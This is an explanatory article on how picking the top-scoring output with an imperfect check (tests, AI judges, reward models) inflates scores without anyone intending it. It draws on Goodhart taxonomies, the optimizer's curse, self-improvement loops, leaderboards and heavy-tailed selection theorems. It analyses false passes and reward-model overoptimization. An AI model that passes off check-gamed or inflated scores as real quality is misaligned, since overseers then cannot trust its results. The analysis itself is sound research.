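# Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects: how selecting outputs with an imperfect check games the check without intent

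## Selecting outputs with an imperfect check

Many AI systems produce several candidate outputs for a request and keep only one. A check, which may be a set of tests, another AI model or a person, scores each candidate, and the system keeps the highest scorer or the first candidate that passes. Checks make mistakes, so a candidate can reach the top because it is good, because the check overrated it, or, most often, because of both. The kept output therefore tends to be worse than its score indicates, even if neither the model nor the people who built the system tried to fool the check. This effect is related to Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops working once people use it as a target. Researchers agree that the effect exists but disagree about how much harm it does.

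### One loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks a language model for a function that sorts invoices by due date. The model writes a version, and a test suite runs it on sample inputs and counts how many outputs match the correct answers. Because the model picks its words partly at random, asking again yields a different version, and the system can use this in two ways. Under *best-of-N*, it draws N versions, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Under *retry until pass*, it draws versions one at a time and keeps the first that the check accepts.

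Both are ordinary product features. OpenAI's *Command line options*, a manual page for the coding agent Codex, lists a best-of-N setting for one to four attempts at a task. Anthropic documents a command in its coding agent, Claude Code, that takes a completion condition from the user. After each turn, a separate, smaller model checks from the conversation whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude starts another turn. Codex has a similar command, which OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends for long jobs with a verifiable stopping condition.

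A check, which many papers call a "verifier", is whatever judges the outputs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) lists unit tests, majority votes among the candidates, AI judges, and reward models, which learn to predict how a person would rate an output, as examples. The choice of check can matter more than the supply of candidates. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Iyengar reports that repeated samples from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but a majority vote picked a correct answer for only about 43%.

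Some notation helps. Let V be an output's *true quality*, meaning how good it is by the standard the check stands in for. For the invoice function that standard is correct sorting of every list a user might supply, including lists that appear in no test. Let U be the *score* the check reports, and let the *error* X be the score minus the true quality, so that

U = V + X.

The equation holds for any check because X is defined as whatever is left over, so any substantive conclusion depends on what one assumes about X. Thomas and Kwa (2023) acknowledge in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that splitting the score this way might be unnatural in some cases.

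Suppose a model writes five versions of a program and an AI judge marks each out of 100. (The numbers are invented, and in practice nobody sees the two middle columns.)

| Version | True quality V | Error X | Score U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 67 | −4 | 63 |
| B | 58 | +3 | 61 |
| C | 70 | +12 | 82 |
| D | 75 | −1 | 74 |
| E | 60 | −10 | 50 |

The judge's five errors add up to zero, so its scores are right on average. Best-of-5 keeps version C, which scores 16 points above the average. C is only 4 points better than the average version, and the other 12 points are error. Those 12 points are the *shortfall*, the amount by which the selected output's true quality lies below its score. Version D is the best of the five programs, but it loses because the judge doesn't overrate it.

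Scoring C again would expose a lucky score if the judge's marks varied from one reading to the next, but often they don't. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. An error of that sort depends on the output as well as the judge, and C was then lucky to be written in a way that judges like.

V and U can also each be 1 or 0, as when a program is either right or wrong and a test suite either passes or fails it. The harmful error is then the *false pass*, a wrong output that the check accepts (V = 0, U = 1, X = +1). *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) gives an example from programming contests. The task was to maximise a total score by repeatedly removing adjacent pairs of elements from a list. One candidate program passed the benchmark's whole test suite but failed on a newly generated input.

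The *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. People easily confuse it with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is what a user of the loop cares about. Suppose one draw in five is correct, and the suite accepts every correct program and one wrong program in ten. Out of 100 draws, 20 correct programs pass and so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The false-pass rate is 10%, but 8 of the 28 accepted programs, or 29%, are wrong. The check's *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is therefore 71%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the general rule for retry until pass with independent draws. If each draw has probability s of passing and probability b of passing while wrong, the probability that the first accepted output comes at draw j and is wrong is (1 − s)^(j−1) · b. Summing over j gives b/s, the probability that the accepted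 output is wrong. The loop takes 1/s draws on average, about 3.6 in the example.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

The British economist Charles Goodhart presented his law in a paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the following year. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace this wording through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

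*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) distinguished four causes of this kind of failure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more formally. Two of the four matter for selection.

The *regressional* effect is what happened to version C. Selecting for a high score selects for both true quality and error, because both raise the score, so the true quality of the selected output predictably falls short of its score. Garrabrant's example is basketball, where height helps, but the best player of the day was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four, since any inexact measure produces it.

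In the *extremal* effect, the relation between score and quality itself changes, so that the two go together among ordinary outputs but not among outputs with extreme scores. For example, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this effect can arise. First, the measure may simplify a relation that someone learned from ordinary cases. A judge that has learned that well-commented code is usually good might give its top mark to a file that is nearly all comments. Second, the system may actually behave differently under extreme conditions, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

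Garrabrant also gives a geometric version. Each possible output is a point, with its score on the horizontal axis and its quality on the vertical axis. The two are correlated normal variables, except that no output can lie outside a large circle around the average. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest score, its quality will usually be good as well. As you draw more and more points, the one you keep approaches the rightmost point of the circle, where the score is as high as it can be and the quality is exactly average. The correlation helps at first, but eventually the circle's boundary determines the result. Without the circle, this extremal effect disappears, though the regressional one remains.

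The *causal* effect occurs when someone raises the score without improving quality, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. The *adversarial* effect occurs when someone with other aims exploits the measure, like an aspiring professional player who lies about their height. Garrabrant considers the adversarial effect the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional effect is not really a Goodhart effect, because a measure that was imperfect before selection, and is no worse at the top of its range, is still as good a measure as it was. On this view, the effect shows only the obvious point that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when quality and error are independent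 and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the correlation between score and quality within the top slice of scores shrinks towards zero as the slice narrows, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call such a case "benign" because average quality keeps rising. The post's objection is therefore half right, since the score remains a good guide to which outputs belong in the top slice but becomes a poor guide to ranking them within it.

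### Light tails, heavy tails and independent error

How far the regressional effect goes depends on how often the check makes a really large mistake. An error is *light-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially fast as that size grows, and *heavy-tailed* if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution is the standard light-tailed case. Power laws are the standard heavy-tailed one. (Others exist: Thomas and Kwa use a density proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed without being a power law.)

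To compare the two, we define the typical size of an error as the median, so half of all errors are larger. We use a power law in which doubling the size divides the chance of an error that large by four.

| Error larger than | Normal error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| typical size | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 × typical | about 1 in 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 × typical | about 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 50 |
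| 10 × typical | about 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 200 |

At twice the typical size, power-law errors are rarer than normal errors. Someone who inspected a few dozen of a check's mistakes could easily fail to tell which kind of error it makes. At five times the typical size, power-law errors are about 27 times as common as normal ones, and at ten times, normal errors are so rare that the comparison no longer matters.

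A selection loop searches this part of the distribution. Among ten thousand draws, one would expect the largest normal error to be around six times the typical size and the largest power-law error around seventy times. Thomas and Kwa explain that with normal errors, each further step up reduces the probability by a much larger factor than the one before (of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five), so a very high score most likely combines some quality with some error. They also explain that when both quality and error have heavy tails, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from one or the other.

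An error is *independent* if its distribution is the same for good and bad outputs. A tired human grader whose marks drift by a few points, regardless of the essay's quality, makes roughly independent errors. A test suite that never tries an empty list makes errors that are not independent, because the omission inflates the score of a program that crashes on empty lists but doesn't change the score of a correct program.

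Independence requires more than errors that average out to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a check whose error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but still depends on quality because very large errors are more common at some levels than at others. Thomas and Kwa assume independence in their own analysis and describe it as a really strong assumption that real life violates. They say the same of their other main assumption, that optimising for a score amounts to looking only at outputs with high scores. This is close to a literal description of best-of-N, though it seriously simplifies what happens when a model is trained.

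### What makes the gaming unintended

*Check-gaming* means passing a check, or scoring well on it, without having the quality the check is meant to measure. It is sometimes deliberate, as when a programmer opens the test file and writes a function that returns the listed answers.

In best-of-N, neither the model nor the designer aims to fool the check. The model writes what it would have written without scoring, and the designer wants good programs and uses the score for lack of anything better. The gaming comes from keeping one version and discarding the others. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that regressional and extremal effects require only selection pressure, with no opponent and no one intervening to raise the score.

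Loops in real products are more complicated than repeated independent draws. When the checking model in Claude Code finds the condition unmet, it gives a reason, and Claude uses that reason to guide its next turn, so later attempts depend on the check. The checking model also doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude's work has added to the conversation.

### How serious the effect is

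Garrabrant called the regressional effect "by far the most benign" of the four. On this view, selection mainly inflates the score, so the top scorer is still the best choice, and a sensible user keeps it but discounts its score. Thomas and Kwa think this depends on the tails of the error and quality distributions. They show that if errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough compared with it, increasingly hard selection eventually yields an output no better on average than an unselected one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the distinction between light and heavy tails to training language models on human feedback. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the worst outputs have the largest errors, hard selection favors those outputs and does worse than picking at random.

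Which of these views fits a given system depends partly on whether the argument applies to pass/fail checks, since they have no extreme scores to select. It also depends on the size of the rare errors that real test suites, reward models and judges make, which no theorem can establish. There is also a dispute over whether gaming a check requires intent or can result from selection alone.

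## The view that selection only inflates the score

*Goodhart Taxonomy* claims that when only the regressional effect is at work, the highest-scoring option is better on average than any lower-scoring option. The view that selection only inflates the score rests on this claim. Whether the claim holds depends on how quality and error are distributed.

### The normal model

The view is easiest to defend when true quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. Suppose both have an average of zero, so that an output with V = 0 is of average quality, and the check is right on average. What true quality should we expect from an output that scores u?

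Try predicting V as a fixed fraction r of the score, and look at what the prediction misses, V − rU. Since V and X are independent, the covariance of V with U is just Var(V). The covariance of the miss with U is therefore Var(V) − r(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero when

r = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence. With this r, the miss averages zero at every score, high or low, and so

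E[V | U = u] = ru.

The fraction r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in quality. Expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. A worse check makes the line less steep, but it never slopes downward.

In an appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this identity for any averages. They also cover errors that aren't normal but stay within a narrow band around their average. If quality is normal, the formula is then off by an amount that becomes negligible relative to the error's variance as the band narrows, so small errors of any shape behave much like normal ones.

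Suppose quality and error each have a variance of 1, so that r = 1/2. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the highest-scoring of 10 outputs has an expected score of about √2 × 1.54, or 2.18, half of it from quality and half from error.

| Draws | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Shortfall | Best true quality among the draws |
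| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

True quality more than doubles between 10 draws and 1,000, as does the shortfall. A winner that scores 3.55 has an expected quality of 1.77 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the chance that it is worse than an average output is about 1 in 160.

Even a very bad check selects an output that is better, on average, than a random one. If the error's variance is 9 instead of 1, r falls to 0.1, and the best of 100 draws scores about 7.9 but has a true quality of about 0.8. Nine tenths of the apparent gain is error, and a perfect check would have found an output this good in about three draws.

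### The optimizer's curse

A check can be unbiased for every output and still overestimate the winner on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it. Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

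The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, so the estimate is furthest off when the choice matters least. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, put the disappointment at 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation in true value, 0.21 when they differ by two and 0.07 when they differ by three. (An error in their simulation had made the original figures too low, for instance 0.22 instead of 0.54.) Over the same range, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 73% to 92% and then 98%. With three equal options the chance is 33%, the same as a blind guess, but any choice is then as good as the others.

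*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same distinction, arguing that the curse lies in an overly optimistic estimate and not in bad decisions. The post's example is a decision tree with many possible situations and two options in each. An analyst picks the better-looking option in every situation, then averages the estimated payoffs to value the whole tree. That average is too high, and the errors don't cancel over many situations because the analyst favors positive errors every time. A coding service would make the same mistake if it ran best-of-10 on thousands of requests and advertised its average winning score, and adding more requests would not remove the bias.

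A reader of the post compared this with contractors bidding for a job, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse. The two cases have a similar structure, but the contractor loses money because the bid commits them to the mistaken estimate. In best-of-N, the inflated score does comparable damage only if someone acts on it, for example by releasing a program without human review because it scored above 80.

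In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study experiments in which a company tries several versions of something and adopts the one that did best. They distinguish the error in estimating the winner's quality from the loss caused by choosing the wrong version. In the invoice example, the winning program, C, scored 82 but had a true quality of 70, a shortfall of 12 points. The best program, D, had a true quality of 75, so the *regret*, the quality lost by not choosing the best option, was only 5 points. The other 7 points of the shortfall are the amount by which C's score exceeded D's true quality. Berman and colleagues prove that the shortfall always equals the regret plus this excess.

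Lowering C's score to 70 would remove the shortfall but would not change the regret, which depends only on which option one picks. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, taking the top scorer gave the lowest regret whenever the options truly differed.

### Why the best output seldom wins

The last column of the table shows a loss that correcting the score cannot repair. In each row, the winner is clearly worse than the best draw. *Why the tails come apart*, a 2014 post, explains why this is so common. The best tennis players serve fast, but the fastest recorded serves belong to players who are good but not the very best of their time. The post argues that counting is enough to explain this pattern, without assuming that too much of a good thing does harm.

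Its toy example adds intelligence and conscientiousness to get wealth, but the same argument works if quality and error add up to a score. Suppose that in a huge batch, ten outputs are four standard deviations above average in quality and around 500 are three above. Probably none of the ten will have an error of +2 standard deviations or more, but about eleven of the 500 should. Each of those eleven scores at least 5, which beats a better output with an ordinary error. The best outputs lose because there are too few of them for one to be likely to have a large positive error as well.

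Under the normal model, the size of this loss is easy to state. The winner's expected quality is r times the standard deviation of scores times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The best available quality is the standard deviation of V times the same maximum. Dividing one by the other cancels the maximum and leaves the standard deviation of V over that of U, which is the correlation between score and quality. Here it is 0.71, and the winner reaches 71% of the best available quality in every row of the table. (The 2014 post calls this kind of fraction "R-square", but its arithmetic uses the correlation itself.)

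The loss can also be measured in draws. Picking the best of 100 draws with this check gives about as good an output as picking the best of 16 with a perfect check, and picking from 1,000 is equivalent to picking from fewer than 60 with a perfect one. Most of the draws are wasted, but a developer who can generate them easily could accept that.

The normal model also puts numbers on how slowly the score loses its value as a guide among the top scorers. For equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all outputs, 0.38 in the top tenth by score, 0.30 in the top hundredth, 0.25 in the top thousandth and 0.18 in the top millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive the general form. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of quality. As the top slice α narrows, the correlation within it approaches

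1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

The decline is slow because it depends on the slice's size only through the square root of a logarithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a rule of thumb that the score remains a useful guide in slices larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). That threshold is the top seventh if errors are half as spread out as quality, and the top 1 in 3,000 if they are a quarter as spread out.

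Even between two outputs in the top thousandth, a higher score is still weak evidence that an output is better. The 2014 post, written with charities in mind, concludes that the charity you rate highest is probably not the best but that "your best bet remains your estimate".

### Self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in a loop where a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a small, fixed set of test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. The score is accuracy on that set, while true quality is accuracy on items of that kind in general, which Hu and Tang estimated with 600 items that the loop never used for selection.

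Their formula for the overstatement is the normal model again. The best candidate's measured gain over the current instruction exceeds its true gain, on average, by

(1 − r) · σ · κ + E[c].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains within a round, excluding any error they share, and r is the fraction of the corresponding variance that is real. κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. c is the shared error, which arises because the loop compares every candidate with the same current instruction on the same items. It averages zero if the items are fresh. Without c, the formula gives the shortfalls in the table above.

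Requiring a candidate to beat the current instruction adds some selection, even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by e points, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of e. The loop adopts the rewrite only if the error exceeds e, and errors that large average about 1.53e. An adopted rewrite therefore appears, on average, to raise accuracy by about e/2, although it lowers accuracy by e.

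The advice to take the top scorer is therefore incomplete for a loop of this kind. Selection beats the average candidate, but the average candidate may be worse than the version it would replace. Hu and Tang found that the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model. In the worst case they consider, all candidates are equally harmful, so the output gets steadily worse even though every replacement the loop accepts is measured as a gain. They classify this as a regressional Goodhart effect, so even the most benign of the four types can do harm when a loop adopts whatever looks better.

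In theory, requiring a larger measured gain solves the problem. If candidates change accuracy by μ on average and errors are independent, the loop should adopt the top candidate only when its measured gain exceeds −μ · Var(X)/Var(V), where X is the error and V is the quality. If rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, the threshold is 5 points when error and quality have equal variance, and 20 points when the error's variance is four times as large.

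Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study with small Qwen models on three tasks (sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, and grade-school mathematics), with eight runs per condition. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score exceeded its accuracy on the unused items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions, but not for mathematics. On the question-sorting task, the smaller model gained 24 points instead of 14.

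The bank messages come closest to a pure case of score inflation. With 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on the unused items fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise. Earlier exploratory runs had suggested a real loss on this task, but it didn't replicate.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. Hu and Tang compared the plain loop with three alternatives. One set the acceptance threshold using the formula above and data from pilot runs, and with 16 items it finished 2.1 points lower on average (p = 0.06). Another chose a winner on half the items, adopted it only if it also won on the other half, and finished 1.6 points lower. The third, a conventional significance test, rejected so many good rewrites on the question-sorting task that it lost 7 to 12 points. Stricter rules may not have helped because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps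 its inflated score as long as the loop reuses the same items. New instructions have to beat that score, so the plain loop is already stricter than it appears. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the mechanism.

The overstatement also appeared in GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions for language models. When it selected on 16 items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on the question task, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank messages, it reported a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. These reported gains come from the scores GEPA uses internally to select. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the finding doesn't cast doubt on them.

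### Leaderboards and tuned prompts

A public leaderboard selects the best of N models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the leaders' scores on 14 benchmarks is luck. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of a benchmark's tasks, reranked the models on it, and recorded how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled that excess down to account for the full benchmark's larger number of tasks.

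The estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. The two largest overstatements came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Adjusting for the estimated overstatement lowers that score to 78.3%.

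A 0.9-point correction is comparable to the margins that decide first place. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the benchmark. To test the correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

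Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied what happens when developers tune prompts before reporting a result. They used mathematics and law questions, eleven open-weight models and two automatic tuners. The best prompt's own score averaged between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and tuner. For law questions with a random-search tuner, using that score to judge whether tuning had helped gave the right answer in only 15 of 44 cases.

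Zhang and colleagues' own method repeatedly splits the questions into two parts, weights the prompts by their scores on one part and measures them on the other. Its estimates were within 0.2 points of the reference on average. But the reference uses the same weighting, in which a lead of 10 percentage points in accuracy raises a prompt's weight by only about 11%. The reference is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlisted prompts, and some of the gap between it and the winner's score may exist because the winner really is better than average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules, so the range of 1.0 to 3.1 points doesn't measure inflation alone.

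The errors in all of this work come mainly from testing on too few items. Such an error comes from averaging many separate marks, each between 0 and 1, so its distribution is close to normal. It can be detected by testing on fresh items. The measurements therefore support the mild view under conditions that favor it. If the marking rule rewarded something other than quality, scores on the fresh items would have the same flaw, and the comparison would not reveal it.

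### Correcting the winner's score

Under the normal model, the obvious correction is to multiply the winner's lead over the average by r. When r is 1/2, a winning score of 3.55 becomes 1.77. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which combines each estimate with prior beliefs, and describe it as "disciplined skepticism".

If the check is equally reliable for every candidate, shrinkage scales each candidate's lead over the average by the same factor. This corrects the reported score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same output is selected. If reliability varies, shrinkage can change the choice. Suppose an AI judge marks short answers well (r = 0.8) and long ones poorly (r = 0.4). A short answer's score of 3 shrinks to 2.4 and a long answer's score of 4 shrinks to 1.6, so the short answer has the higher expected quality despite its lower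 original score.

Estimating r is difficult. Repeated readings don't settle it, because a judge that always overrates confident prose will give the same scores each time, making r look close to 1. Hu and Tang could estimate r from their loops' own records because their errors came from the choice of items. Shrinking the gains by that estimate removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 items. Within a single setting, though, the corrected gains were still off by as much as 8.5 points, because the method can't detect an error that all candidates share. Berman and colleagues found that no correction is best everywhere. The uncorrected score did best when the options differed greatly, but when they differed little, it was better to choose on one part of the data and estimate on another. Choosing a correction therefore requires a rough idea of how much the options differ.

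The other remedy in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is to pick the winner with one check and score it with a second, whose errors are independent of the first's. Because the second check wasn't used to pick the winner, its score is right on average. Machine learning researchers do this when they hold back some data for testing.

Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. It removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

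A second check gives an unbiased measure only if nobody selects with it. If someone rescores the five finalists and keeps the new leader, selection inflates that leader's second score too. Selecting with the second check may still be sensible. In the equal-variance model with 100 draws, averaging two independent checks of the same reliability and picking the top average raises the winner's true quality from 1.77 to 2.05. The averaged score then overstates that quality by about 1.02, and no unused check remains to measure the error. A developer with two checks can use the second to choose better or to measure without bias, but needs a third to do both. Independent checks are also hard to find, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

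### What the view assumes

The most important condition is that the check's error is independent of the output's quality. Without it, expected quality does not necessarily rise with the score, and bad outputs with large errors can fill the top of the ranking.

A higher score never lowers the expected quality if the check's errors are independent of quality and the logarithm of their density is concave. Normal, uniform and exponential errors meet the second condition, but heavy-tailed errors don't.

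The advice to take the top scorer also assumes that the check is about equally reliable for all candidates, and that the alternative is an average draw rather than something better the user already has. The model applies only to checks that give scores on a scale, not to pass-or-fail checks.

Gao and colleagues infer from their identity that true quality would always rise with the score if the regressional effect were the only one. In their experiments with reward models, however, true quality rose and then fell. They conclude that either the errors violated the assumptions or another Goodhart effect was present.

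## The view that rare large errors decide the outcome

The normal model gives steady gains partly because normal errors are almost never very large. Thomas and Kwa in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa and colleagues in a follow-up paper, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang study what happens when a check occasionally makes a huge mistake. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of quality, and they conclude that the tail of the error distribution then determines whether hard selection improves quality.

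### A check with a rare glitch

In this version of the normal model, quality and error each have a variance of 1, but a glitch in the check gives 1 output in 1,000 a score of 100. Ordinary scores seldom reach 5, so a glitched output wins whenever the draws include one, with ties broken at random. Because the glitch hits good and bad outputs equally often, a glitched winner has average quality, which is zero here. The winner's expected quality is therefore the normal model's figure for N draws multiplied by 0.999^N, the chance that none of the draws is glitched.

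| Draws | Chance of a glitch among them | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | True quality without the glitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 3.1 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 12.7 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.9 | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 99.4 | 0.02 | 2.60 |

Going from 100 draws to 1,000 multiplies the average winning score by five and nearly halves the true quality. Quality peaks at about 1.61, near 130 draws. Making the glitch ten times rarer moves the peak to about 900 draws, where quality reaches 2.07.

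Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for quality that stays within fixed bounds. If a check misjudges a share π of outputs, in any way, the expected quality of the winner of N draws changes by at most Nπ times the range of quality. With 10 draws and a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is at most 1% of the range. But if the rare errors follow a power law, the winner's quality eventually returns to average as N grows, however rare the errors are. So no test with up to K draws can rule out a fall with more draws, because a rare enough defect would hardly show within K.

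The example simplifies by giving every glitched output a score of exactly 100, which leaves the check no way to rank them. If the glitch instead added 100 points to the usual score, the check would still rank the glitched outputs against each other. With 100,000 draws, about 100 outputs would have the glitch, and the winner's quality would be about 1.77, the same as if a check without the glitch had picked from 100 outputs. A glitch of one fixed size therefore means that reaching a given quality takes 1,000 times as many draws, but it doesn't limit how good the winner can get. Selection fails permanently only if larger and larger errors keep turning up often enough to beat better and better outputs, as happens when the errors have a heavy tail.

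### Why a high score is a compromise or a single extreme

A score of 6 in the normal model could come from a quality v of 3 and an error x of 3, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The probability density of a combination is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2). The squares add up to 18 for the even split and 36 for the other, so the even split is e⁹, or about 8,000, times as likely. A single normal variable so rarely reaches 6 that a high score nearly always comes from quality and error both being high.

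Now let both densities be proportional to exp(−√|x|), the heavy-tailed example that Thomas and Kwa use, and consider a score of 100. An even split has a joint density proportional to exp(−2√50), or about exp(−14.1). Putting all 100 points on one side gives exp(−√100), or exp(−10), so a lopsided split is about 60 times as likely as the even one. This happens because the density falls more slowly as a value grows, which makes one very large value more likely than two moderately large ones with the same total.

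If the tails fall like exp(−x^c), the change happens at c = 1, the exponential case. The exponent then depends only on the total, so every way of splitting that total is equally likely.

If quality and error have identical heavy tails, a very high score is due to quality half the time, so selecting by score is still worthwhile. But a small advantage for the error can remove this benefit. Suppose the distribution of quality has the same shape as that of the error but half the spread. A score of 100 is then about 60 times as likely to come entirely from error as entirely from quality, and a score of 400 about 4,000 times as likely. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the output is ordinary and the check has made a mistake.

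### The two selection theorems

Kwa and colleagues model selection as keeping a random output whose score is at least some threshold t, and they study its average quality as t rises. Best-of-N works much like this, with a threshold that rises with N. Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that V and X are independent and that

- V has a finite mean;
- X is *subexponential*, meaning that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows;
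- for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

On this view, E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], so in the limit the selected output is no better on average than a random one.

Subexponentiality is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and it makes the single-extreme argument exact. Suppose two independent errors come from the same subexponential distribution. A large total requires only one large error, and either of the two can be the large one, so as the threshold rises, the probability that the total exceeds it approaches twice the probability that a single error does. Power laws and log-normal distributions are subexponential.

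The last condition requires quality to have a much lighter tail than the error. If the chance of an error above t falls as t⁻³, the chance of a quality above t has to fall faster than t⁻⁴. If it falls as t⁻³·⁵ instead, almost every output with a score above t is still an ordinary output with a huge error. A share of roughly t⁻⁰·⁵ have a quality of around t, however, and they add about t⁰·⁵ to the average, so average quality keeps growing as t rises.

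The proof looks at how the threshold reweights outputs of different quality. An output of quality v passes if its error is at least t − v, so passing multiplies its weight, relative to an output of quality zero, by P(X > t − v) / P(X > t). Kwa and colleagues divide the possible values of v into four regions, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t:

- Below −h, outputs are too rare to matter, and the threshold makes them rarer.
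- Between −h and h, where nearly all outputs lie, the error's tail is so flat that the weights are all close to 1. The distribution of quality hardly changes.
- Between h and t − h, an output needs both a fairly large quality and a fairly large error, and subexponentiality makes this coincidence negligible.
- Above t − h, quality alone nearly reaches the threshold, but the third assumption makes such outputs too rare to affect the average.

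Only the second region is left, and selection has barely changed quality there. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above x falls as x⁻³, and the threshold is 100. Raising an output's quality from 0 to 2 then multiplies its chance of passing by about 1.06. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the same improvement multiplies that chance by about 80 million.

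Theorem 6 is the counterpart for light tails. It again assumes independence and requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to tend to 0 as t grows, which holds for normal errors but not exponential ones. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, average quality among outputs above the threshold t grows without bound as t rises. For any quality level c, an output below c needs an error larger than t − c to pass, whereas an output above c + 1 can pass with an error of t − c − 1. As t grows, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1, so almost none of the outputs that pass are below c. This is true for every c, so the average eventually exceeds any given level.

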